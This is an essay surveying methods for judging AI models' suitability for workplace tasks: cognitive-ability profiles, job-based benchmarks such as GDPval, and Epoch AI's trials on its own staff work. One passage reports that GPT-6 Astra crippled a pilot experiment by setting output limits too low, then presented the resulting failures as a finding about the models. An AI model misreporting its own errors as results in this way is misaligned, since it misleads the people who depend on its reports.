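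The transcripts suggest that a better predictor might measure whether a model asks for missing information and notices when a person has misunderstood it. Cognitive tests try to isolate similar abilities. But Bean and colleagues did not give the models any cognitive tests, so their results are evidence against two kinds of benchmark but don't show that cognitive tests predict any better. The conversations took place in late 2024, and newer models may ask better questions. The participants also weren't ill, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully or less clearly.

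### Matching cognitive profiles to jobs

In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) make the most direct attempt to apply cognitive testing to office work. They describe models and jobs in terms of the same abilities and calculate how well the two match.

For the models, they began with 18 abilities, including working memory, planning, language and understanding what other people think. As in ADeLe, language models rated how much of each ability a question requires, here for more than 19,500 questions from 22 benchmarks. The researchers dropped two abilities because the two rating models' ratings for them did not agree. Many of the other 16 tended to occur in the same questions, so the researchers could not measure them separately from a model's answers and merged them into eight. They then estimated the ability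 levels of six models from Google and OpenAI, from GPT-4o mini to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The data on jobs came from a survey of employees in six areas of work, including warehousing, data and programming, administration, and customer service. After quality checks, 410 responses remained. Each employee picked the five most important activities in their job from a list of 18, such as problem solving or building rapport. For each activity, the employee then chose the five abilities that mattered most and divided 100 points among them.

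The suitability score is the weighted average of the model's ability levels on the paper's logarithmic scale, with those points as the weights. Suppose two models have the following levels on three abilities, and employees give those abilities the following weights for two activities.

| | Language | Social understanding | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A's level | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Model B's level | 4 | 3 | 4 |
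| Weight for answering customers' emails | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Weight for organizing a product launch | 20% | 10% | 70% |

For the emails, model A scores 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.8, and model B scores 3.7. For the launch, A scores 2.7 and B scores 3.9. A company would try A on the emails, though the two score nearly the same there, and B on the launch.

The company can't tell from the score whether B can organize the launch. Employees rated how important planning is compared with other abilities, and planning could well get 70% of the points for a team lunch too. B would then score 3.9 for both. If the lunch requires planning at level 2 and the launch at level 5, B plans more than well enough for the lunch but not well enough for the launch. Prunty and colleagues describe the scores as comparative and recommend using them to choose what to try first, but say that a pilot is still necessary.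 To forecast success, they would have to rate the demands of actual work tasks on the same scale as the benchmark questions, but for most jobs nobody has a suitable collection of tasks to rate.

### What the matching study validated

To check the first half of the method, the researchers created 20 artificial test-takers with known ability levels, simulated their answers to the benchmark questions and estimated the levels from those answers. The estimates correlated with the true levels at 0.76 to 0.92 across the eight abilities. Suitability scores based on the estimates put about 90% of pairs of test-takers in the right order.

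This check is necessary because a method that can't recover a known profile is no use for an unknown one. But the researchers simulated the answers with the same formula they used to analyze them. If real models combine their abilities in some other way, the estimates could be wrong and this test would not reveal it. The survey also passed a check, since employees recruited through companies and those recruited online largely agreed about which abilities each activity needs.

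Neither check involves a model doing a job. Prunty and colleagues leave validation against the results of real deployments to later research, so the suitability scores have not yet been shown to predict how well models perform at work. Such validation is particularly important here because the weights describe how people do the work. The paper gives the example of programming, where people rely heavily on planning but a model may succeed by recognizing patterns.

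The results also leave it unclear how much the profile adds to a single number. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest suitability for all 18 activities, and Gemini 3 Flash was always second. The ranking changed little because employees gave most of their points to the same few abilities whatever the activity, mainly planning, language and several kinds of memory. There were some changes among the other four models. For example, GPT-4o mini ranked first among them for building rapport. But a buyer choosing between the six would still have chosen Gemini 3.1 Pro for every activity, and a general index might have led to the same choice with much less effort.

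The profile could be more useful for deciding which work to give to a model. All six models were strong in knowledge, language and social understanding and weak in planning and in reasoning about objects, which a general index cannot show. In 35 responses from one company, communicating and researching were the best candidates, while problem solving was important but poorly matched. Comparing activities requires more caution than comparing models, because the rating scales were not designed to make level 4 in memory equal to level 4 in planning. An activity can therefore look suitable partly because of how the researchers defined the levels.

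### Benchmarks made from jobs

The opposite strategy is to test models on tasks close to the job rather than on abilities, as an employer does with a work sample. *GDPval* (2025) has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Each task requires the kind of finished product a professional would deliver, such as a legal brief.

In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) estimate, with only low to medium confidence, that GDPval's tasks cost at least $500,000 to make. They built a substitute for less than $1,000. A small language model played a worker in a given occupation and wrote requests that such a worker might send to a chatbot, and a stronger model checked that the requests were realistic and answerable. This produced 50 requests for each of 43 GDPval occupations. Ten models answered them, and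 another language model judged each answer against one from OpenAI's o3-mini.

The models' rankings on these requests had an average correlation of 0.67 with their rankings on GDPval tasks for the same occupation. With ten models, a typical model was about two places away from its GDPval rank. Each occupation has only about 30 GDPval tasks, so the GDPval rankings are noisy, and even an excellent predictor's correlation with them would be well below 1.

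Wan and colleagues then compared occupational benchmarks with general benchmarks as predictors of GDPval results, which is the most important comparison here. In most cases, the occupational benchmarks correlated with GDPval at least as strongly as the general ones did, and seven of nine results were statistically significant. The paper's introduction describes the occupational benchmarks as more predictive than general ones, which is a stronger claim than "win or tie in most cases". A tie doesn't justify building a new benchmark, and the researchers didn't test whether adding the occupational scores improves on predictions made from the general scores alone.

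It is also uncertain how much the occupations contributed. Models ranked in much the same order from one kind of work to another, as in the study by Prunty and colleagues. In an analysis of requests from real users, 37 work activities had a clear best model, and in 35 of them it was OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. Its wins over o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro may reflect the judge's taste as well as the quality of the work. If job-specific content mattered a lot, the winners would probably vary more. Some of the occupational benchmarks' success might come from their format, since they and GDPval both ask for open-ended work that a judge compares with someone else's. That would fit Zhu's finding that economic benchmarks do not form a factor of their own.

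The ten models differed most in performance when the task was to advise or instruct someone and least when it was to keep records. Even a work sample that closely matches the job may therefore not help a company choose a model for record-keeping, because all the candidates do about equally well.

Job-based benchmarks must also sample the right jobs. According to research that Wan and colleagues cite, 39.7% of benchmarking effort goes into subjects like mathematics and coding, although the related occupations account for only 3.5% of US jobs. *ORQA* (2026) is meant to widen the range with questions based on authoritative information about each occupation, because a high score on an abstract test doesn't imply that a model can help a mechanic or a nurse. By contrast, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, consider it a mistake to choose fields by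 their share of the economy. They made 206 tasks in the fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design and finance. Buyers can use the tasks that resemble their own work without settling this dispute.

Wan and colleagues compare one kind of benchmark with another, and their outcome measure is also a benchmark. GDPval tasks come with instructions and materials, whereas an employee often has to find out what the client wants. *GDPval* describes plans to add more interaction and context in later versions.

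### General scores and acceptable work

Epoch AI, which publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, has tested models on its own staff's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, describe tasks such as designing graphics and planning research projects that require a model to gather context and use tools. Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to one another. The test covered 11 tasks and six models, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

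In October 2026, the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met an average of 65% of the requirements. Hong and colleagues say that a human employee who handed in any of this work would have had to revise it or start again. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style. The models generally did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that required judgment.

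Epoch AI repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the standard for employees, not even the two in the title, which scored highest on the general index.

The index may still rank models well despite these results. In October, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 tied for first place on it, with Claude Fable 5.1 just behind, so the two best models at Epoch AI's tasks were also near the top of the index. But nobody could tell from the index whether their work would be good enough to use. AUROC and calibration differ in the same way.

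An average of 65% is also further from usable work than it sounds. If a task has ten requirements and the model meets each with a probability of 65%, independently of the others, it will meet all ten only about 1.3% of the time. To succeed in half its attempts, it would need a probability of about 93% for each. Real requirements are not independent, and some are harder than others, but the example shows how an average can rise for a long time before a company can hand the task to the model.

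The Remote Labor Index measures the share of freelance projects that AI systems can complete from start to finish. Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, reports that the best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. Claude Fable 5 had the best rate in the July test, and GPT-5.5 completed 6.3% of the projects. Because these rates change so quickly, any forecast of them will soon be out of date.

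Epoch AI's test covers one small organization, and its choice of tasks makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If researchers remove every task that models master, the remaining tasks will always make models look unready.

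Models can rank differently on Epoch AI's narrower indices than on its general index. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on the general index but three points behind on the software engineering index. Kan and colleagues similarly rank GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on their job-like tasks but describe it as bad at software engineering. A software company would do better to use the software engineering index, which comes from ordinary benchmarks and requires no cognitive test.

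Epoch AI's tasks would be a good test of cognitive profiles because they have real outcomes, which the suitability scores lack. Six models and 11 tasks give 66 results. As a baseline, a forecaster could combine a general index with the other models' average on each task, which shows how hard the task is. Ratings of each task's demands and a profile of each model would be worth using only if they predicted the differences that remain, such as one model doing unusually well at a task on which most of the others do badly.
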